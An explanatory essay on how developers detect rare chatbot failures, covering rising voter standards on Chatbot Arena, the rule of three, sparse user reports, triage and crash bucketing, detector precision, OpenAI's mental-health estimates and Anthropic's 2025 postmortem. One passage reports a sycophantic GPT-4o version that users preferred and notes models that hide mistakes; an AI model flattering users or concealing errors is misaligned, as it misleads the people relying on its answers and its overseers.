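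Harder prompts could produce the same pattern without any change in the voters. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or maths, and seven labels of difficulty, and the rise was still 1.63 points a month. For easy, single-turn English prompts, it was 1.30 points. A company might also run a "fixed" model with different settings, which would often change the length of its answers. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points. Website redesigns did not account for the rise, since the share also rose between them.

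The arrival of new voters doesn't fully explain the rise either. It was 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter with themselves, and 2.30 when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair at least a month apart, though few votes allowed that comparison. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Using better AI elsewhere may therefore have raised people's standards.

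A site can correct for this drift if it keeps some unchanged models in circulation. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 such models. For each model, they measured the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that from the change in the model's own share. If a model's share rose by 5 points over a season and the other pairs' share rose by 4.5, the corrected rise would be half a point. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse from 17 to three.

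The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including harder prompts, so its success does not prove that the voters changed. The released log contains no text, and the recorded features of prompts explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair of models. People who enjoy testing chatbots may have written trickier questions as the models improved, in ways that these features miss. The "same voter" is identified only by a network address, which several people can share. The typical vote also came from a pair that had been on the site for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short ones.

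The cause of the rising standards is also uncertain. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so its effect is hard to tell apart from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so any effect of exposure must be slow. All the voters had chosen to visit a site for comparing AI, so standards among ordinary users may have risen more slowly. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have levelled off since then.

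### Which comparisons survive

Rising standards do the most damage to comparisons over time. On Chatbot Arena, the average model of August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so a developer with only those two figures would see no progress.

For example, suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution, and users reject any answer more than one standard deviation below the average, which is 15.9% of answers. Over a year, a new version raises the average by half a standard deviation, and users raise their threshold by the same amount. They still reject 15.9%, so the improvement doesn't appear in the ratings. If the developer had run both versions at the end of the year, users would have rejected 30.9% of the old version's answers and 15.9%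 of the new one's.

Testing two versions on similar users at the same time therefore ranks them correctly, as long as users can see the difference in quality. The measured size of the gap is less reliable. At the start of that year, users would have rejected 15.9% of the old version's answers and 6.7% of the new one's, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. Rankings that count "both are bad" as half a win for each side have a similar weakness. For example, if the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and those votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total because more people reject both answers, its lead on a chess-style scale shrinks from about 75 points to 59, though neither model has changed.

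Testing two versions at the same time does not help when one is better at pleasing people or hiding its mistakes. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o on users from the same period, so users' rising standards could not have misled it, but the comparison still failed because users liked the more sycophantic version. To detect this problem, a developer has to check the answers against something other than approval, such as whether the code ran, whether an expert finds the advice sound, or whether the user still agrees with it a month later.

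## How the size of the user base affects the search for rare failures

No developer can check every answer against something other than approval, so engineers looking for a rare failure need to know which conversations to open. User reports can lead them there. The argument that reports stop working at a very large service has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rare failures mostly appear after release, because earlier tests are too small to contain them.
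2. Users report only a few of the failures they meet.
3. The number of reports grows with the number of users, but the number that staff can read grows more slowly.
4. A larger user base therefore makes a rare failure harder to find.

The premises are largely true. The conclusion doesn't follow from them as it stands, because more users also produce more cases of most failures.

### What testing before release can rule out

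If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a conversation drawn at random avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who has seen no failure in *n* trials can ask how high *p* could be before that result became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who claimed their operations had no complications. After 300 operations without an injury, a surgeon can rule out an injury rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate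 of 0.5%.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At four minutes each, about the time Chiang and colleagues' graduate students took to judge a comparison, those trials would take 200,000 hours of work. If one of the trials produced a failure, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would need 4.7 million trials.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the rate.

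Tests of language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). A perfect result on 3,000 conversations suggests only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. In a service with a billion conversations a day, a rate just under that would still produce nearly a million failures daily. If the true rate is one in a million, the test will almost certainly miss the failure, and the service will produce about 1,000 cases on its first day. Jones and colleagues try to narrow this gap by forecasting rare behaviour from small tests.

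The limit is weaker still for any one group of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age band in a trial. If 60 of the 3,000 test conversations were in Hungarian, the test would rule out only failure rates above 5% in Hungarian.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators nevertheless use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and the review warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A side effect that affects one patient in a million would get a limit of one in 100 if the trials had only 300 patients.

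All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble ordinary use, but testers can also search for a specific failure. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 asks for a child's dose of a medicine, and that the chatbot gets 1% of those doses wrong. The failure occurs in one conversation in a million, so a random test would need 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of containing it. A tester who thought of asking about children's doses would need only 300 questions for the same chance. The first premise is therefore false of many failures, though it is true of those that nobody thought to test for and those that are rare whatever the user asks.

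### How few failures users report

Low response rates support the second premise. Google's engineers clicked a thumbs button in about 2% of their conversations with a coding assistant. They rarely expressed strong feelings in what they typed either. Nam and colleagues classified only about 0.2% of turns as extremely negative, a category that covers deep frustration and swearing.

Much of the feedback that users do give contains little information. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, reports that earlier research found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and short replies to be noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

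People might report serious failures more reliably than minor ones. Published figures for AI products don't settle this, but medical researchers can compare reports of drug reactions with hospital records. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Severe reactions are not always reported more often. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, 71.6% of whom had a report on file. The Australian study covered a single centre, so it may not be typical, but the contrast suggests that the reported share of serious failures can vary widely.

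An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a failure is absent. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered the question, burglary must be rare, but if 10% answered, it could be common among the rest. The rule of three can take this into account. If affected users report a share *r* of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* conversations without a report is

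3 / (n × r)

If there are 10 million conversations and users report one failure in 100, the limit is 3 in 100,000. A developer who ignored *r* would claim a limit of 3 in 10 million. If users cannot recognise the failure at all, *r* is zero and the absence of reports sets no limit. Because *r* is usually unknown, official guidance cited in the drug-safety review advises against deriving the frequency of a side effect from the number of spontaneous reports.

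A large service can find rare failures even when users report few of them, provided someone reads the reports. If a failure occurs in one conversation in a million and users report 1% of cases, a service with a million conversations a day receives one report every 100 days, while a service with a billion receives ten a day.

### Whether readers can keep up

The third premise has some historical support. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* recounts that when Windows and Office reached tens of millions of computers in the late 1990s, Microsoft found that having programmers sort error reports one by one no longer worked. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of people with access to an AI system affects how well its operator can monitor it and intervene, but offers no measurements.

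Reports can even grow faster than use. Between 1998 and 2005, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*

A company can hire more people to read reports as its user base grows. At two minutes per report, about four full-time employees can read 1,000 reports a day. A service with a thousand times as many users would need about 4,200 employees to read the same proportion of its reports. A company of that size could probably afford them if it made this a priority, so the assumption that reading capacity won't keep up with the user base reflects how companies tend to spend their money. A company could also have a language model read every report, but then the main constraint would be the model's mistakes instead of staff time.

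### The same fault in a small and a large service

The conclusion is easiest to test on two hypothetical services, one with a million conversations a day and the other with a billion. In both, users report 1% of conversations, those who encounter a rare failure are no more likely than others to send a report, and staff read 1,000 randomly chosen reports a day.

| | Small service | Large service |
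|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Reports a day | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Share of reports that staff read | 10% | 0.01% |
| **Failure in 1 of every 100,000 conversations** | | |
| Cases a day | 10 | 10,000 |
| Reports of it a day | 0.1 | 100 |
| Average wait until staff read one | 100 days | 100 days |
| **Fault in 100 conversations a day** | | |
| Reports of it a day | 1 | 1 |
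| Average wait until staff read one | 10 days | 10,000 days |

The size of the user base doesn't change how long it takes staff to come across the failure with a constant rate. The large service receives a thousand times as many reports of it, but staff are only a thousandth as likely to read each one.

The second fault affects 100 conversations a day, however many other people use the service. It might come from one customer's setup, such as instructions a hospital has added to the chatbot. As the service grows, the hospital's one report a day is mixed in with 10 million others instead of 10,000. Staff would come across it within a fortnight at the small service, but would take an average of 27 years at the large one.

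Both results follow from a simple formula. If staff read *C* reports a day at random, then

reports of the fault that staff read per day = C × the fault's share of all reports

As a service grows, a failure that occurs at a constant rate stays the same share of feedback, while one confined to a fixed group of users becomes a smaller share. Many real failures probably fall between these extremes. For example, if total use grew a thousandfold and use in Hungarian only tenfold, someone reading feedback at the same pace would take 100 times as long to find a failure that occurs only in Hungarian.

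The formula doesn't include the response rate. As long as more reports arrive than staff can read, halving everyone's response rate leaves every wait in the table unchanged, because the fault's share of the reports stays the same. But if users who met the fault were ten times as likely as other users to send a report, all four waits would be about a tenth as long. The second premise therefore matters less to the argument than it seems to.

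These waits are averages, and actual waits vary widely by chance. If the average wait is 100 days, staff have a 37% chance of reading no report of the failure in the first 100 days. By the rule of three, they would need 300 days for a 95% chance of reading at least one.

Another measure of how hard a failure is to find, besides time, is the number of conversations that go wrong before staff read a report about it. At the small service, each case of either fault has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a report that staff read (a 1% chance that it is reported, then a 10% chance that staff read the report). At the large service, the chance is one in a million. On average, a thousand conversations therefore go wrong before staff read about the problem at the small service, compared with a million at the large one.

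If staff read a fixed number of reports, chosen at random, a larger user base means they take longer to find any fault whose cases grow more slowly than total use. The wait does not grow for a failure that occurs at a constant rate. With more users, any fault also affects more people before staff read about it.

If the large service hired a thousand times as many readers, it would come across the hospital's fault every 10 days, as the small one does, and would read 10 reports of the constant-rate failure a day.

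A large service probably also has more faults of the hospital's kind, because it has more customers with unusual setups. If it had a thousand such faults, each affecting 100 conversations a day, its staff would read a conversation affected by one of them every 10 days on average. They would find faults as often as the small service's staff, but any particular customer could still wait decades for the staff to find theirs.

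### When software groups similar reports

Staff who read feedback at random leave most of the large service's evidence unused. The service receives 100 reports of the constant-rate failure every day, and staff would notice them immediately if they were grouped together.

Suppose that software could sort reports perfectly by their underlying cause and alerted an engineer once a cause had produced 20 reports. The constant-rate failure would trigger an alert after 200 days at the small service and after less than five hours at the large one, so size would become a great advantage. The hospital's fault would trigger an alert after 20 days at either service, so size would no longer be a disadvantage. In every case, about 2,000 conversations would have gone wrong before the alert. Random reading allows a million at the large service, so sorting would be far better there. It would be worse at the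 small service, where staff already read a tenth of all reports and random reading allows only 1,000.

Grouping also lets a large service notice when a failure becomes more common. If a new version doubles the constant-rate failure to 2 in 100,000, reports of it at the large service rise from about 100 a day to 200. Chance typically moves a count of 100 by about ten, so the jump would be obvious within a day. At the small service, reports would go from one every ten days to one every five, and it would take months to distinguish the change from chance.

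*Debugging in the (Very) Large*, a paper on Microsoft's crash reports, calls scale both "the primary obstacle and the primary solution". But crash reports contain technical details that software can compare, whereas two users may describe the same chatbot fault in completely different words.

Even perfect grouping would not help the hospital if the engineers worked through the groups from largest to smallest. At the large service, each failure that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations produces 100 reports a day, while the fault affecting the hospital produces one. The hospital would have to wait until the engineers had fixed the more common failures or changed the order.

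### Screening every conversation

A developer can run an automatic detector, such as a language model that looks for one kind of failure, over all its usage logs instead of waiting for user reports. The detector also finds failures that users never noticed, but its own errors become a problem when the failure is rare.

Suppose that 10,000 out of a billion conversations contain the failure. A detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations (its false positive rate) would flag 9,000 real failures and about a million harmless conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain the failure, would be about 0.9%, or one in 112.

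If *p* is the failure rate, the precision is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.001 × (1 − p))

Precision depends on how rare the failure is. The size of the service affects the length of the queue but not precision, because the formula does not include the number of conversations.

| Failure rate | Precision | Flags among 1 million conversations | Flags among 1 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 9,990 | 10 million |
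| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1,899 | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 1,090 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 1,009 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.09% | 1,001 | 1 million |

With a failure rate of one in 100,000, staff who read 1,000 flags a day could read nearly all of the small service's flags each day, but would need almost three years to read one day's flags from the large service.

The queue's usefulness depends on the developer's aim. To help every affected user, staff would have to go through the million harmless conversations to find the 9,000 real cases, and they would still miss another 1,000 that never enter the queue. The detector works very well if the developer only needs to confirm that the fault exists and study it. Staff who read 1,000 flags a day at random would find about nine real failures a day, compared with one every 100 days among randomly chosen reports. Even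 at a precision of 0.9%, the failure is about 900 times as common in the queue as in ordinary traffic.

Estimating the failure rate from the flags is much harder. The detector flags about 0.1% of conversations, which is 100 times the true failure rate of 0.001%. A developer who knew the detector's error rates exactly could correct for them. But if the false positive rate were 0.11% and the developer believed it was 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 12 times too high, because the error of 0.01 percentage points is ten times the true failure rate.

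For about half of the flags to be real failures, the detector's false positive rate would have to be close to the failure rate, here about one in 100,000. A stricter detector usually misses more real cases. Proving that it was strict enough would also require, by the rule of three, running it on 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

A second detector could check the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 8,100 of the 9,000 real cases. But the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes. A detector for suicidal intent might wrongly flag a novelist's draft of a suicide note, and a second detector would flag it for the same reason.

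A detector also finds only the kind of failure it was built to find. It could search a billion conversations for wrong doses and still miss the hospital's fault if nobody had thought to look for it. User reports don't have this limitation, because users can complain about problems that no engineer has anticipated.

### OpenAI's figures on rare sensitive conversations

OpenAI faced this measurement problem when it tried to count the ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put each group of these users at a small fraction of 1% of weekly users. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), and the third column below uses that total to convert the shares into numbers of people.

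| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

A service with a million weekly users and the same shares would have 700 people in the first row. OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", while news reports such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) emphasised the number of people. Both descriptions are accurate. The share affects how hard the conversations are to detect, and the number of people affects how much harm a fault in handling them could do.

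The shares cover conversations in which users seem to be in distress, whether ChatGPT answered well or badly, so they are not failure rates. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis.

The share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do, because one such message in a week is enough for a user to be counted. The two figures for suicide are harder to compare, since the share of users covers only explicit signs and the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The three groups overlap, so adding their shares would count some people more than once. The combined share is between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users, or 1.2 million to about 3 million people.

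OpenAI warns that small differences in method can significantly affect the numbers, and that its estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. It says catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000. At that rate, the invented detector would flag about 11 harmless messages for every real one.

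The announcement does not give the detector's precision or false positive rate, or explain whether OpenAI corrected the shares for errors. If 0.07% were the uncorrected share of users flagged, and the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, only about 0.02% of users would have shown real signs. If it made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%. "More than a million people" is therefore a reasonable but imprecise indication of scale.

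Rarity also affected how OpenAI tested its models' answers. OpenAI would have to draw about 10 million messages at random to collect 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, so it also built tests from conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, its automated graders rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's answers acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI points out that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

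What counted as a bad answer was also uncertain. Mental health experts who rated whether the models' answers were desirable agreed with one another in 71% to 77% of cases, and better detection of the conversations would not remove their disagreement.

For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only relative improvements. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not report how common they were before or after. The published figures are compatible with either 1% or 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent receiving such an answer, which would be 12,000 or 120,000 people a week.

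## Isolating one fault among millions of reports

No developer has software that sorts reports perfectly by cause. With it, the developer of a large service would notice a common failure within hours. Triage (deciding which reports engineers investigate first) instead takes several imperfect steps. Staff or software discard reports that don't concern a fault, group those that seem to share a cause, and rank the groups. Engineers then try to reproduce the fault and find its cause.

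Reports can get lost at every step. Suppose 30 users report that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a children's medicine. A filter mistakes four of these reports for idle chat and discards them. The grouping software puts 16 of the remaining 26 together and scatters the other ten among unrelated complaints. If engineers receive an alert only when a group reaches 20 reports, nobody investigates, even though the company received 30. Both loss rates are realistic. A filter that researchers built for feedback on the Chinese app WeChat lost a similar share of reports, and the grouping software's loss rate is close to Microsoft's highest estimate for its own crash reports.

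### Discarding irrelevant reports

WeChat is a messaging app with over a billion users and many attached services. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied all 50,378,766 items that users of six of these services submitted through the feedback forms in one year. One of the researchers works for Tencent, WeChat's owner. The services are not AI systems, but few AI developers have published anything comparable about their own feedback.

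The researchers first read 10,000 items chosen at random, of which 4,450 had nothing to do with a system issue, such as a crash or a message that would not send. Some users asked how much money they could transfer per day. Others suggested a yawning emoji or complained about their boss. The researchers then trained a classifier on 8,900 of these items, half of them about system issues, and ran it on the full set.

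| Service | Feedback items | Share about system issues |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat (messaging) | 16.4 million | 66.54% |
| WeChat-Work | 20.4 million | 10.94% |
| WeChat-Info (articles) | 7.8 million | 16.59% |
| WeChat-Pay | 2.3 million | 28.28% |
| WeChat-Game | 2.9 million | 60.50% |
| WeChat-Reading | 0.6 million | 29.40% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the high share for games to badly made games from other companies. They explain the messaging service's share by noting that its users must choose a category and a subcategory before typing, which may deter people with nothing to report. The extra steps may also deter people who have met a real fault, and the study could not count the reports they never sent.

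The percentages in the table are rough. On test items, the classifier recognised 86% of the real issue reports and wrongly accepted roughly 7% or 8% of the irrelevant items. If it made the same errors on WeChat-Work, where most items were irrelevant, the true share of real issue reports there would be only 3% to 5%, and most of the items it accepted would be mistakes. The overall figure for the six services is 34%, but the researchers got 55.5% when they read the random sample themselves. The classifier's measured errors are too small to explain that gap. The researchers also found by reading that a large part of the feedback is irrelevant, so that finding does not depend on the classifier.

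The classifier missed 14% of real issue reports, and that figure matters more to someone looking for a rare fault. A filter learns from past reports, so it will probably miss unfamiliar ones more often. Jiang and colleagues noticed that reports of system issues tend to contain stock phrases such as "cannot use". A user who writes that a chatbot encouraged him to leave his wife uses none of these phrases, so a filter could easily mistake his report for a personal story.

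To check whether old feedback is a good guide to new feedback, the researchers also compared the issue reports that followed eight versions of each service. They found that the mix of topics hardly changed, which supports using past reports to train a filter for common problems. But this comparison could miss a new fault, because a few dozen reports of it would barely alter the mix among the 10,000 or so that followed each version.

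### Grouping crash reports

Microsoft has grouped crash reports automatically since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* explains that when a program crashes, the Windows computer builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the exact position in the code. Microsoft puts reports that probably share a cause into one group, called a bucket. In over 90% of cases, it already has enough data about the error, so the computer sends only the label and the bucket's count goes up by one. Otherwise, the computer may also send part of its memory. Microsoft's servers then apply about 500 rules to refine the grouping. The most important rules work back through the functions that were running and pick the one most likely to have caused the crash.

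This grouping can fail by splitting one bug across many buckets. In an early version of Office 2010 installed by 9,000 Microsoft staff, the company estimated that up to 18% of Outlook reports and 37% of PowerPoint reports may have been in the wrong bucket. These are upper limits because Microsoft counted every bucket with a single report as a mistake. Its engineers had learned over ten years that real bugs always occur more than once. That rule is sensible for crashes, which computers report automatically, but a developer may get only one report of a chatbot fault that few users notice and fewer report.

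Splitting can hide even a very common fault. Microsoft (2020) calls this "bucket spray" in a post on its developer blog. If the label includes something that changes every time, such as the time of day, a fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day produces tens of thousands of buckets with one report each. No bucket grows large enough for the system to file a bug automatically.

The software can also put two bugs into one bucket, and engineers may then fix only one and close the bucket. Microsoft found this less common and expected the mistake to correct itself, because reports of the second bug would keep arriving after engineers fixed the first. That works only if someone keeps watching the bucket after closing it.

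Grouping reports can reveal causes that no single report contains. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events. It found that 96% of the affected computers were running the same driver (a small program that operates a piece of hardware), which another company had written. Far fewer than 96% of all computers had that driver, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its code. Grouping also isolated bugs in Windows NT and Office that engineers had missed for more than five years because they occurred too rarely to catch in a laboratory.

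### Why complaints about AI answers are harder to group

A crash stops a program at a particular place in its code, so two crashes with the same cause often produce the same label. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the software has usually run to the end without crashing, and no position in the code marks where the answer went wrong. The developer has only the user's description and, if the user submitted it, the conversation.

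One fault can lead to very different descriptions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that put Thai or Chinese characters into some of Claude's English answers and obvious syntax errors into some of its code. One user would complain about a foreign language and another about a program that didn't run. Software that groups reports by their wording would separate these complaints, much as a changing timestamp separates crash reports of the same bug.

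Different faults can lead to the same complaint. "Claude has got worse" could refer to a server error, a changed setting or a new set of instructions. Some people will write it because their standards have risen, and others because they had bad luck. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even a version with no new fault gives some bad answers. A crash report always means that something went wrong in the computer, but a complaint about an answer may not point to any fault an engineer could fix.

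In seven of Microsoft's conventional software products, a bug from an automatic report was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as one that a person had reported directly. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* attributes the difference to the contents of the reports, since automatic ones record the program's internal state and people describe only what they saw. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the bugs people reported may also have been harder to fix or less important. A chatbot's developer can attach some internal details to each complaint, such as the model version and the server that produced the answer, but these help only if the fault correlates with one of them.

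### Ranking the groups

Microsoft's programmers usually started with the largest buckets, because fixing those helped the most users for each hour of work. In the early version of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs caused 30% to 50% of all reports. The smallest buckets, which made up about 90% of the total, held only a quarter of the reports. A programmer looking for a rare but serious bug would therefore have had to search through most of the buckets.

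Ranking by size makes sense if serious faults produce more reports. Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do, using the company's issue tickets, which are engineers' records of known issues and their causes. They collected all 509 tickets from one year that included user feedback and graded each one's severity from 1 (highest) to 5.

| Severity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
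|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 5 | 10 | 43 | 391 | 60 |

More severe issues generally drew more reports, but one level-1 issue drew only 321 and one level-2 issue drew only 15, while a level-5 issue drew 10,500. A team that ranked these three by number of reports would have started with the least severe.

The tickets probably overstate how well the number of reports indicates an issue's severity. A ticket exists only if someone found the issue, and staff are most likely to miss severe issues with few reports. The top two severity levels also contain only 15 tickets, too few to show how often a severe issue draws little feedback. The number of reports may be an even weaker guide to severity for chatbots, because users often don't notice a serious error.

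Jiang and colleagues read the feedback behind the severe tickets and found no clear signs of severity in its wording. The support engineers they interviewed agreed, and said that judging severity requires knowing the particular service and sometimes checking its code or logs.

The researchers then tested two features that software can measure, sentiment and length. For each service they drew 240 negative, 240 neutral and 240 positive issue reports, and judged by hand which ones seemed to describe a severe issue. On the messaging service, 24.2% of negative reports seemed severe, compared with 19.6% of positive ones, a difference that could be chance. Negative reports were clearly more likely to seem severe than both neutral and positive ones only on the games service (39.2%, compared with 17.5% of positive ones). Similarly, long reports were significantly more likely than short ones to seem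 severe on only two of the six services, WeChat-Work and WeChat-Pay.

These tests measured how severe a report seemed, not how severe the issue turned out to be. The researchers also counted a report as severe only if it explained clearly when the issue occurred. That should have favoured long reports, since such an explanation takes some space, but length was still a poor guide to severity.

Jiang and colleagues considered a user's past reports more promising, but their evidence is thin. They examined the 159 people who sent the severe-looking reports from the messaging service in the sentiment test. Of these, 79 had sent no other feedback that year, and nine of the remaining 80 had reported other severe issues. The study doesn't give the same figure for people who sent trivial reports, so readers can't tell whether nine out of 80 is high. Giving priority to people who had reported severe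 issues before would also delay reports from the half who wrote only once that year.

### When one common complaint hides another

Instead of ranking groups by size, a developer can look for complaints that are unusually frequent for one feature or one customer. Drug regulators use this method, called disproportionality analysis, to look for side effects. If a drug appears in 1% of all reports, chance alone would put it in about 1% of the reports of any given reaction. In general,

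expected reports = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

If the database contains many more reports than expected, experts examine them. The comparison corrects for size, so a dozen reports can be enough to make a little-used drug stand out.

Disproportionality analysis fails when another drug produces a great many reports of the same reaction. Those reports raise the expected number for every drug, which can make a real excess look normal. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Health Organization's database of almost 40 million reports, involving the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and now account for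 43% of reports of the condition.

By 2003, the database had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine, while the formula predicted 23, so the drug looked safer than average in this respect. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, 14 reports remained and the expected number fell to 6. The excess would have been visible in 2003, but in the full database it didn't appear until 2010. It would have given experts a reason to investigate seven years earlier, though an excess of reports doesn't prove that venlafaxine causes the reaction.

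The same thing could happen with complaints about a chatbot. Suppose a developer has a million reports, of which 20,000 are about invented sources. A web search feature accounts for 50,000 of the million reports and 15,000 of those about invented sources. A law firm that uses the chatbot has sent 1,000 reports, 30 of them about invented sources. The expected number for the firm is 20, so its ratio of actual to expected reports is 1.5. If the developer investigates only ratios above 2, it will not investigate the firm's reports. Without the search feature's reports, the expected number would be about 5.3 and the ratio about 5.7.

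Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Let *a* be the masking product's share of the reports of the reaction, and *b* its share of all reports. Removing the product multiplies the ratio for any other product by

(1 − b) / (1 − a)

This assumes that no report names both products. In the example, *a* is 75% and *b* is 5%, so the law firm's ratio rises by a factor of 0.95/0.25, or 3.8.

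Strong masking seems to be rare in drug databases. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, examined almost 50,000 pairs of drugs and reactions in two databases. Most pairs showed at least slight masking, but only 0.003% showed important masking, mainly among rarely reported reactions. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (2013) found that removing the masking reports added only 3% to the total number of signals. But for some reactions, including heart attacks and rhabdomyolysis, it added 25% to 50% and revealed signals one to two years earlier. A small overall effect therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on a particular reaction. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI products, where a single popular complaint could easily dominate a category.

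Publicity can cause the opposite error, making a group look suspicious when nothing is wrong. Up to 1998, the same drug database had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. After a fraudulent study, later retracted, claimed a link, reports jumped to 42 in 1999, against an expected 0.4. Fusaroli and colleagues call this notoriety bias. A widely shared post claiming that a chatbot has become lazy could produce a similar jump, even if the model had not changed.

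### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

After choosing a group of reports, engineers must still reproduce the fault and find its cause. Both can be hard, as Anthropic found in August and September 2025, when three separate bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made answers worse over the same few weeks.

| Bug | Models affected | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Worse answers |
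| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August until 2 September at the latest | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August, with reversals from 4 September | The most probable word sometimes dropped out |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

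The bad answers were also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went to the same one, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Three bugs affected different models at different rates, so the complaints contradicted one another and pointed to no single cause. Anthropic says the result looked like "random, inconsistent degradation".

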